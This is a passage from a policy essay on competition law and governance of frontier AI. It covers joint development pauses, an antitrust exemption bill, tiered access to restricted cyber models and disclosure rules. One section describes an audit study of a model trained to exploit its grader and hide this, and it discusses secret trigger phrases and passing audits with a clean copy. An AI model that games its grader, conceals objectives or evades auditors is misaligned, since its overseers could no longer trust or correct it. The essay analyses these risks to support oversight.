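The September exchange is a closer case. A court can infer an agreement from an invitation and the replies, even without a signed contract. But praising a proposal in public is different from committing to a date or a limit, so the plaintiffs would need evidence that the companies did more than praise it.

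### Pauses triggered by failed tests

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who study AI governance, have proposed the most developed scheme for a joint pause. Felstead describes how it would work:

1. Testers check frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. The developers investigate the dangerous ability and find ways to reduce the risk.
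5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds set in advance.

The third step causes most of the legal trouble because it lets one company's test result limit another company's output. If Anthropic's model fails a test of whether it helps users with pathogens, OpenAI has to stop work on its own model, even if that model hasn't failed any test.

Alaga and Schuett suggest several versions, and the legal risk depends on how firmly each one binds the companies.

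| Version | What makes a company pause | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low | Rivals may carry on |
| Auditor-run | Its contract with an auditor that its rivals also use | Medium | A court may treat the contracts as one agreement |
| Contractual | Its agreement with its rivals | High | A court may condemn it outright |

In the auditor-run version, rivals sign no contract with each other, but the arrangement may still break antitrust law. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Apple had illegally organised an agreement among five e-book publishers to raise prices, even though it had signed a separate contract with each. An AI auditor would have a much better motive, but as with the publishers, each company would sign because it expected its rivals to sign.

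To trust one another, companies that agree to slow down need firm commitments, inspections, a duty to report failures and penalties for those who break the deal. Felstead notes that these features also prove that an agreement exists and show what is in it, which would help a plaintiff. A vague understanding would be legally safer but would probably collapse as soon as one company had a model worth billions to release.

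A law requiring developers to stop when a model crossed a danger threshold would remove most of this problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Amodei's November plan for the government to control the pace of frontier AI development would have the same advantage. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### How much does the law really hold companies back?

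Rivals already cooperate on some safety work. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, though only ones they had already released. Members of the Frontier Model Forum also share some information, but its director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter distillation.

Just Security gives two examples of joint delays that could help the public. Companies might want to restrict their new models at first so that Chinese labs could not distil them, but this would fail if a rival released a similar model widely. They might also want to give government testers more than the 30 days in the June executive order, but each might be unwilling to do so alone for fear of falling behind.

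The companies have an interest in blaming the law for their not cooperating, which they may not want to do anyway, and the Just Security article defends a bill that its writers helped to shape. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller). Both sides could be right, because sharing test methods is fairly safe under existing law, but a joint pause is not.

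### New guidance from the agencies

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce federal antitrust law. In December 2024 they withdrew the guidelines on cooperation between competitors they had published in 2000. In 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into replacing them, and several organisations, including the research institute RAND, asked for guidance on AI safety. Felstead would like the agencies to explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason instead of condemning it outright.

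Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also preferred guidance to an exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name them. One said agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law. Another said federal regulation of AI would be better than any private agreement, because the developers had already shown that they lacked the right incentives.

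Guidance from federal agencies would not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing the companies. A company can ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan, but the answer often takes months. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research from being automatically ruled illegal and from triple damages, but it excludes agreements to limit output.

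Companies once had similar worries about sharing information on cyberattacks. The agencies published a reassuring statement in April 2014, but Congress still found it necessary to pass an exemption 20 months later, in December 2015. That would be a long time in AI. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, that length would grow 32-fold in 20 months.

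### The July bill

The 2015 exemption was the model for the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks introduced in the Senate on 23 July. It would let companies share information about AI security risks and also agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI. The agreement would have to address at least one of six risks:

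- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distils, develops or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems, with serious effects on security or public health.
- People largely lose the ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system.
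- AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms.
- Weak security lets someone gain unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

Companies that were sued would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce these risks. "Exclusively" means that only an insubstantial part of the action may have another purpose. A company could therefore lose its defence over an email about using a delay to protect sales.

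Before a joint delay, the companies would have to send the Justice Department a written notice explaining the risk and the proposed limits. They would not need the department's approval. The department would have to keep the notice secret from the public, so customers might never learn that there was an agreement to challenge.

The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) says in its summary of the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* that price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts would stay illegal, but the bill's text applies that explicit ban only to information sharing. For joint delays, the main protection is the requirement that their purpose be exclusively safety. Suppose one company agreed to delay its biology models while another delayed its cybersecurity models. Each would have one fewer rival in the market where it didn't delay, and a court would have to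 decide whether they had intended this.

The bill also sets no time limit and does not require a delay's benefit to be worth its cost. If the companies proved their good faith, the Attorney General could stop a delay only by showing that it would probably increase the covered risks overall. A delay that cost customers billions and made the world very slightly safer would be legal. Requiring approval, an end date and a public summary would fix much of the problem, although waiting for approval could make an urgent pause impossible.

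### Has Congress passed it?

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. The U.S. House's version (2026) has nine sponsors from both parties, including Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced. In late August, FastDemocracy (2026), a bill-tracking site, still listed that referral as the latest action. Both versions will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless the bill passes first.

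Supporters have also tried to add an exemption to larger bills. Bob Latta, the bill's lead sponsor in the House, had proposed a similar one in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

### Is safety a pretext?

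Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to one, because the companies could collude and stifle competition. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). But he does not oppose all cooperation, since he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

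Companies could profit from a pause even if their models were harmless. Suppose three leading companies each spend $10 billion a year improving their models, mainly to win customers from one another. If all three stop for a year, each saves $10 billion and keeps roughly the same customers.

This plan is weak because other developers would not have to stop. In mid-2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber abilities. If the gap is similar in other abilities, a year's pause would let open-weight developers catch up and take customers from the leading companies. A two-month pause would save the leaders money with much less risk of losing customers. Courts and officials should therefore be most suspicious when the same companies repeatedly take short pauses without a failed test to justify them.

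A slowdown could also keep companies in their current ranking. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports that critics fear it would strengthen the leading labs just as many others are trying to catch up. A leader loses part of its lead if it pauses alone, but keeps all of it if its follower has to pause at the same time. Alaga and Schuett's scheme would protect the leader by requiring any follower with a similar model to pause too.

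The scope of a pause also matters. If the companies delayed only their releases, they could keep using their best models for their own research while customers and smaller rivals waited. A pause that covered training and internal use would require the leaders to give up more, so it would be better evidence that they were sincerely concerned about safety.

### How Europe would judge a pause

An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe, where they also sell their models. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A contract to pause AI development fits that description closely. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

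The Commission has already punished companies for agreeing to hold back technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel.

European law is more open than American law to weighing other benefits. An agreement can be legal if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. In 1999 the European Commission used this test to let Europe's washing-machine makers jointly stop selling their least efficient models. It counted both lower electricity bills and reduced pollution as benefits.

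An AI pause would be harder to justify than the washing-machine agreement. Those manufacturers withdrew their worst machines and kept competing to build better ones, while AI companies would hold back their best models. If every frontier company joined, they would struggle to show that substantial competition remained. A short pause after a failed test, limited to the dangerous ability, would be much more likely to be allowed than a general slowdown.

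Companies would also need protection from competition law in China to meet Anthropic's condition that a pause include several countries. China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output or the development of new technology, though it too allows exceptions. A global pause by private contract could therefore be legal in the United States and still expose the companies to fines in the European Union or China.

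## What rules could limit dangerous access without giving a few companies free rein?

Rules can also bind each company separately, so rivals don't have to agree on anything. A government could let a company withhold a dangerous ability but still regulate how it chooses users, how it treats competitors and what its own staff do with the model. Rules about users mainly limit misuse, rules about competitors limit how far dominant companies can entrench themselves, and rules about staff limit abuse by the people in charge.

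### Levels of access and published criteria

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes narrowing access as models become more capable and potentially more harmful. Anyone could use deliberately limited models for learning, even anonymously. Stronger models for research would require registration and proof of identity. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, and the developer could monitor, slow or end their access.

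The scheme sorts whole models into levels, which is too crude for a model with both harmless and dangerous uses, like the one behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Levels work better when they apply to individual abilities.

OpenAI already does this for security work. In late November 2026 it offered three levels of access: ordinary access with standard safeguards, Daybreak Blue with fewer refusals for defensive work such as analysing malware, and Daybreak Red for advanced, authorised testing. Its GPT-6 Cyber model required separate approval in addition to Red access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had replaced its single level of access with three by 6 October.

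OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last factor is vague enough to justify almost any decision. A purchase does not guarantee approval. Individuals cannot apply for Red, however skilled they are.

Officials have been even vaguer about who gets access. In June, the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 organisations, but Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, noted that it was unclear which ones. GovConWire reports that the Commerce Department did not identify its selection criteria.

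When a company publishes its criteria for granting access, applicants can see what they need to fix, and outsiders can check whether similar applicants get similar answers. Impostors can also use the criteria to prepare. The company can limit that problem by publishing what applicants must prove, such as that they have permission to test a given network, while keeping secret how it detects fraud.

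### Equal treatment and appeals

Unequal treatment could hurt competitors most, because the companies that grant access also sell security tools. Anthropic's Claude Security runs on Mythos 5.2. OpenAI sells Daybreak, a suite of security products, and its terms forbid approved users to build Daybreak access into services for their own customers. OpenAI directs firms that want to do so to a separate partner programme. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to models as a new source of competitive advantage in the industry, alongside talent, data and infrastructure.

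Railways and telephone companies have long had a duty to treat customers equally. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman explain that these companies generally had to serve everyone and publish their prices, so that customers could see whether they all paid the same. Under a similar rule, a company with a dangerous AI model would have to serve everyone who meets the safety criteria, including its competitors.

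A regulator could use simple statistics to check whether a company discriminates against competitors who apply for access. Suppose the company approves 90% of applicants overall but only six of ten competitors. If each competitor had a 90% chance of approval, six or fewer approvals would happen only about 1% of the time. The competitors might have sent weaker applications, so the figure would justify an investigation but would not prove discrimination.

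Applicants also need a way to challenge a refusal. Anthropic aims to decide or ask for more information within seven business days, but OpenAI's guide to Daybreak describes no appeal. On OpenAI's community forum, in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant who had tried four or five times was told that verification "does not support retries or appeals". The applicant suspected a software bug, which an independent reviewer could have checked.

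American antitrust law gives rejected applicants little help. Under the essential-facilities doctrine, a company might have to share something its rivals need, but a rival would have to prove that a monopolist controls it, that it cannot feasibly be copied, that the monopolist refused access, and that sharing it is feasible. Because there are several frontier companies, it would be hard to prove even that a monopolist is in control. Narechania and Sitaraman add that the Supreme Court has never adopted the doctrine and has warned that forced sharing may discourage investment. Rejected applicants would therefore probably need a new law.

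Such a law would not have to cover every AI product. Marciniak considers private control most dangerous to people's rights when a service is important to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, the decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them. A restricted hacking model could meet all four conditions, but an ordinary chatbot with several good competitors would not.

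### Access for independent researchers

Independent researchers need more access than ordinary customers because they are checking the company's claims. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, researchers can only send the model requests and read its answers. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to different words. White-box access shows them all of its workings and lets them retrain it.

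Deeper access makes researchers less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but they also need enough time. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, a group that tests whether models deceive people, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Some evaluations last over 20 business days, which lets testers design their own methods and repeat tests that gave unclear results.

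Each outside tester also adds a possible source of leaks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after the work has ended. Its proposed remedies include accounts that expire and giving testers only the access they need. Google supported the project, and frontier companies took part in its workshops, so companies could probably accept the proposals.

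Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not say what that means in practice. The EU's Digital Services Act is a stronger precedent. It lets researchers demand data from the largest online platforms, and a national regulator approves the researchers, so platforms cannot choose only friendly ones.

### Separating clouds from models

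Access rules don't stop a company from using its position in one market to win another. Google, for example, runs a cloud business, trains frontier models and sells applications built on them. It could favour its own models when chips are scarce, or charge rival developers more for computing.

Narechania and Sitaraman propose separating cloud businesses from the companies that build models and applications. The precedent is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred American railways from carrying goods from companies they partly owned, so that the railways had no reason to favour those companies. A regulator can enforce such a rule easily, because it only has to check whether a company is in a forbidden business.

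Separation could also remove a strong competitor. Google's model business gets money and chips from the rest of the company, and would have to find both elsewhere. If it fell behind, the cloud market would be fairer, but fewer companies would be developing the most advanced models. A milder rule would let Google keep both businesses but require it to sell computing to rivals on the terms it gives itself. That rule would be harder to enforce, since a regulator would have to examine prices, waiting times and technical quality, and rivals may be afraid to complain about a supplier they depend on.

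Regulators could reasonably start by requiring equal terms, then require separation if a company repeatedly breaks them. However, a company can entrench itself while the regulator collects evidence.

### Mergers and moving between suppliers

Merger control lets authorities block a purchase before it removes a competitor. It works less well against hiring deals such as Microsoft's with Inflection AI. In 2024 Britain's competition authority found that it could treat that deal as a merger, and then cleared it. Other authorities could require companies to report any deal that moves most of a developer's research staff to a competitor. A rule that is too strict would hurt employees who want to change jobs and investors who want to recover some of their money from a failing company.

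Data portability rules give customers the right to take their data to another supplier, which makes it easier to leave. Narechania and Sitaraman compare these rules with those that let people keep their phone number when they change telephone company. They also suggest a common programming interface, so that a developer could switch an application from an OpenAI model to a Google one with little rewriting.

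In the earlier example, changing supplier took 18 months to pay off. If portability halved the cost of switching, the change would pay off in nine. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act will help by banning fees for switching cloud provider. But exported files do not include everything an AI agent has learned about a customer's work, and detailed records of that work would be valuable to a thief.

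### What the Digital Markets Act covers

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) is the closest existing law to the programme that Narechania and Sitaraman propose, because it imposes duties on companies before any court has found abuse. It applies to "gatekeepers", large companies that many businesses depend on to reach customers. To qualify, a company usually needs at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, as well as high revenue or market value.

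Gatekeepers must let people move their data, and may not unfairly rank their own services above competitors' services. They must also tell the European Commission about planned purchases of other digital companies. The Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. The first gatekeepers had to comply from March 2024.

The EU's Digital Markets Act covers cloud computing and virtual assistants but does not list AI models as a separate category. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers even though they did not meet the usual test.

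The DMA's test also counts users, which is a poor guide to the power of a restricted model. About 200 organisations had Mythos in June 2026, far below the threshold of 10,000 business users. A model could become more important to national security while its owner let fewer people use it, making the DMA less likely to apply.

### Public computing

A government can also compete with the cloud companies by offering computing itself, which Narechania and Sitaraman call a public option. This gives researchers and start-ups another supplier and gives private companies a reason to keep prices down. As examples, Narechania and Sitaraman cite a Japanese plan for a public supercomputer and the US National Science Foundation's proposed National AI Research Resource. They warn that the American project should not just buy computing time from the large cloud companies, since it would then pay the firms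 it was supposed to make less dominant. A cooperative owned by universities and nonprofits could run a similar service.

At $2 an hour each, 10,000 chips would cost about $175 million a year. Training one model with 10²⁶ operations would occupy all of them for about 290 days, leaving little time for other work that year. Public computing at this scale is therefore much better for examining models and trying new methods than for keeping up with the most advanced models. It could also let open-source maintainers use a restricted model in a secure environment they could not afford alone.

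Officials running a public data centre would still have to decide whom to admit. Konwinski objects that Anthropic assumed it had the right to decide who gets access to the frontier, and these officials could make the same mistake. They too would need published criteria and an appeals process.

### What happened when AT&T had to share its patents

In 1949 the US government sued to break up AT&T, the telephone company that controlled the research laboratory Bell Labs, the manufacturer Western Electric and most local telephone networks. Western Electric made over 90% of the country's telephone equipment. The Defense Department lobbied against a break-up because it considered AT&T vital to national defence. AT&T therefore stayed in one piece, but in 1956 it agreed to license all its existing patents without charge and to stay out of other industries.

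The decree freed 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired patents in the United States. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compares how often other companies' later patents cited these patents and similar ones from other owners. Such citations show that an inventor has built on earlier work.

| Later inventions building on the freed patents | Change over five years |
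|---|---|
| By all other companies and inventors | +17% |
| By start-ups and individual inventors | +32% |
| By large, old companies | About +6% |
| In telephone equipment | No increase |

Citations rose by about 1,000 in total, and Watzinger and colleagues estimated that the extra patents were worth up to $5.7 billion in 2017 dollars. The effect may have been smaller. *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, another analysis of the decree, found a 7% rise in citations, although patenting in the affected fields rose by 17%.

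The telephone equipment market, which the lawsuit was meant to open, did not benefit. AT&T kept buying equipment for its local networks from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so rivals could use the patents but had almost nobody to sell to. In the published version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) also found a lasting increase only outside telecommunications. After the government broke up AT&T in 1984, the independent local companies began to buy equipment from outside suppliers, according to ProMarket (2023).

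This supports Narechania and Sitaraman's preference for combining tools. If AI companies had to share their methods but still controlled cloud computing and the main office software, newcomers would do best in markets where those companies did not compete.

Forced sharing would be riskier with AI models than it was with AT&T's patents. Patents are public, so the decree let people use knowledge they could already read. The weights of a frontier model are secret, and nobody can recall them once they spread. AT&T was also a monopoly with a regulated rate of return, which probably limited how much forced sharing hurt its research. An AI company that expected to have to share every invention might invest less. Governments could reduce both problems by requiring companies to license only older methods and models that lack dangerous abilities.

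### Disclosing models that only the company uses

Market tools do little about a model that a company never sells. The company's leaders could use that model for research, lobbying or hacking before outsiders know it exists. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

A broader rule could require each developer to report to a regulator within 30 days of first using a strong new model. The report would cover the model's performance on standard tests, which teams can use it and for what purposes, and whether its safeguards are off. The public would get a shorter version later. Under this rule, a regulator would have known by September about the unreleased August model that Anthropic revealed in December.

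Companies could evade the rule by hiding a model or understating its abilities. Belfield proposes that auditors of large data centres receive anonymous reports on how much computing power customers use. In one version, the auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is busy but not what it is calculating.

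This approach is better at detecting large training runs than dangerous uses of a finished model. Many strong models now need only fairly modest training runs, which a company could hide among its other computing jobs. Disclosure also creates a security risk, because a regulator's list of secret models would interest foreign intelligence services.

### Searching for hidden loyalties

Auditors can search for a hidden loyalty by inspecting a model's training data and the record of who changed it. They can also give the model pairs of requests that differ only in who benefits, and check whether its answers favor one person or company. With white-box access, they can look for signs of the loyalty inside the model.

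Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested a similar audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to hide this. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only send it requests failed.

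Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and someone hiding a real loyalty would try harder to conceal it. The model might show the loyalty only after receiving a secret phrase that auditors are unlikely to guess. Regulators could test auditors by asking a company to plant a harmless loyalty in a copy of its model for them to find. Regulators would also need to check that the audited model's digital fingerprint matches that of the model in use, since a company could otherwise pass the audit with a clean copy.

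### Limits on leaders and governments

The unauthorised changes to Grok show why no single employee should be able to alter what a model tells millions of people. A law could require that two people from different departments approve any change to a model's instructions or training, and that the company keep an unalterable record of each change. It could also forbid companies from using unreleased models for lobbying, financial trading or investigating critics. An outside auditor would check samples of company leaders' requests to the models, much as banks monitor their own traders.

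These limits slow urgent repairs and expose confidential work to auditors. They also fail if the chief executive controls everyone who can approve a change, so at least one approver should report to the board or to someone outside the company.

Companies cannot enforce limits on a government's use of their models when they do not know how it uses them, as was the case for Anthropic after the strike on Iran. Lawmakers could list permitted uses, require separate approval for surveillance and weapons, and give an independent inspector the records of classified use. A leader who controlled the inspector or the courts could ignore these rules, so they work best in countries that already restrain their leaders.

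Whistleblower channels help when the formal checks fail. SB 53 forbids large developers to retaliate against certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it mainly protects staff whose job is to manage serious safety incidents, and it defines a catastrophe by deaths, injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. An engineer who found that a model secretly favoured the chief executive might have no protection. A better law would protect all staff and contractors, cover reports of abuse of power, and let people report directly to a regulator or a legislative committee. Some reports would be mistaken or malicious, so someone would have to investigate them before making them public.

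### A 120-day restriction, step by step

Suppose a company finds that its new model can break into networks that experts have specially protected. It wants to withhold the model for 120 days so that defenders can prepare. The rules below are one way to allow this without leaving the company in sole control.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company reports the finding to a public testing body |
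| 10 | The testers confirm the danger, and applications open |
| About 20 | The first applicants receive decisions |
| About 35 | An independent panel decides the first appeals |
| 120 | The restriction ends unless the panel has extended it |

Any organisation qualifies for access if it proves its identity, shows that it is authorised to test the systems concerned, and keeps its accounts secure. Its size and country make no difference, unless it is under sanctions. Access has two levels. The first lets users find and repair flaws in their own systems. The second is only for professional security testers and lets them build working attacks.

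Having two levels of access limits the risk of admitting more people. Suppose, for illustration, that one applicant in 1,000 is an impostor and the checks catch 90% of impostors. The chance that at least one impostor gets in is about 2% with 200 applicants and about 39% with 5,000. The company should therefore admit many users to the first level and far fewer to the second. Maintainers without secure computers could work through a public facility.

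A panel with a judge, a security expert and a competition expert hears appeals. Neither the company nor the testing body appoints the panel's members, and a levy on frontier developers funds it. The panel decides within ten business days, because an ordinary lawsuit would take longer than the restriction lasts. It can overrule officials as well as the company, which would have helped organisations that the US government left off its lists in June.

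The testing body warns rival AI companies and gives them enough information to test their own models for the same ability, so the companies make no agreement with each other. Rivals can also use the model to secure their own networks, on the same terms as everyone else, but they do not receive its weights or training methods and may not distil it. Security firms get the same version at the same price, on the same day that the developer's own security product starts using it.

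While access to a model is restricted, the company that developed it would have to record all internal use and tell the regulator if it uses the model to develop the next one. Otherwise it could extend its lead while everyone else waited for access. Government agencies would apply for defensive use like any other organisation, and would need separate legal authority to use the model for attacks.

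The restriction ends automatically on day 120, which matches the low end of AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail in hacking. It ends earlier if a comparable model becomes widely available, because the delay would then mostly hurt honest users. The panel can extend it once, by 60 days, if the company names serious flaws that people are actively repairing. A general claim that many flaws remain is not enough, because the slow repairs in Project Glasswing suggest that a company could always make that claim.

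Once the restriction ends, the company can no longer reserve the model for favoured partners. It can sell the model with safeguards or stop giving it to outsiders, so it is not forced to publish a dangerous model. If it sells the model, the two levels can remain, with the same criteria and appeals.

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April. In August, it promised in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* to expand its verification programme to include Mythos. The three levels were in place by 6 October, 182 days after the announcement. Under the rules described here, anyone who qualified could have applied on day 10.

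The company could avoid all these duties by never reporting the model and using it only internally. Disclosure rules and whistleblower protection would then be the main ways to find out about the model.

### Which tools address which danger

Some of these tools work against each other. Equal treatment lets in more competitors, but also more possible impostors. Giving researchers deep access helps them find hidden loyalties, but it also gives thieves more people to target. In the table, "law" means that a binding rule exists somewhere, even if it covers only part of the problem.

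| Tool | Misuse | Abuse of power | Entrenchment | Status in December 2026 | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of access | Reduces | Little effect | May increase | Company practice | Equal treatment |
| Published criteria, equal treatment and appeals | May increase slightly | Reduces | Reduces | Proposed for AI | Screening out impostors |
| Expiry dates | May increase | Reduces | Reduces | Proposed | Time for repairs |
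| Researcher access | Reduces | Reduces | Little effect | Voluntary EU code for AI; law for large platforms | Protection from theft |
| Separating clouds and models | Little effect | Reduces somewhat | Reduces | Proposed for AI | Funding for frontier rivals |
| Merger control | Little effect | Reduces somewhat | Reduces | Law, with gaps for hiring deals | Freedom to change jobs or sell a failing firm |
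| Data portability | Little effect | Little effect | Reduces | EU law | Security of customers' data |
| Digital Markets Act | Little effect | Reduces somewhat | Reduces | EU law, but AI models are not a separate category | Restricted release, which keeps user numbers low |
| Public computing | Depends on screening | Reduces | Reduces somewhat | Small programmes and proposals | Open admission against safety checks |
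| Disclosure of internal models | Reduces somewhat | Reduces | Reduces somewhat | Partly in Californian law | Secrecy from rivals and spies |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Little effect | Reduces | Little effect | Proposed | Protection from theft |
| Limits on leaders and governments | Little effect | Reduces | Reduces somewhat | Mostly company policy and contracts | Speed and military secrecy |
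| Whistleblower channels | Reduces somewhat | Reduces | Little effect | Californian law, with gaps | Confidentiality |
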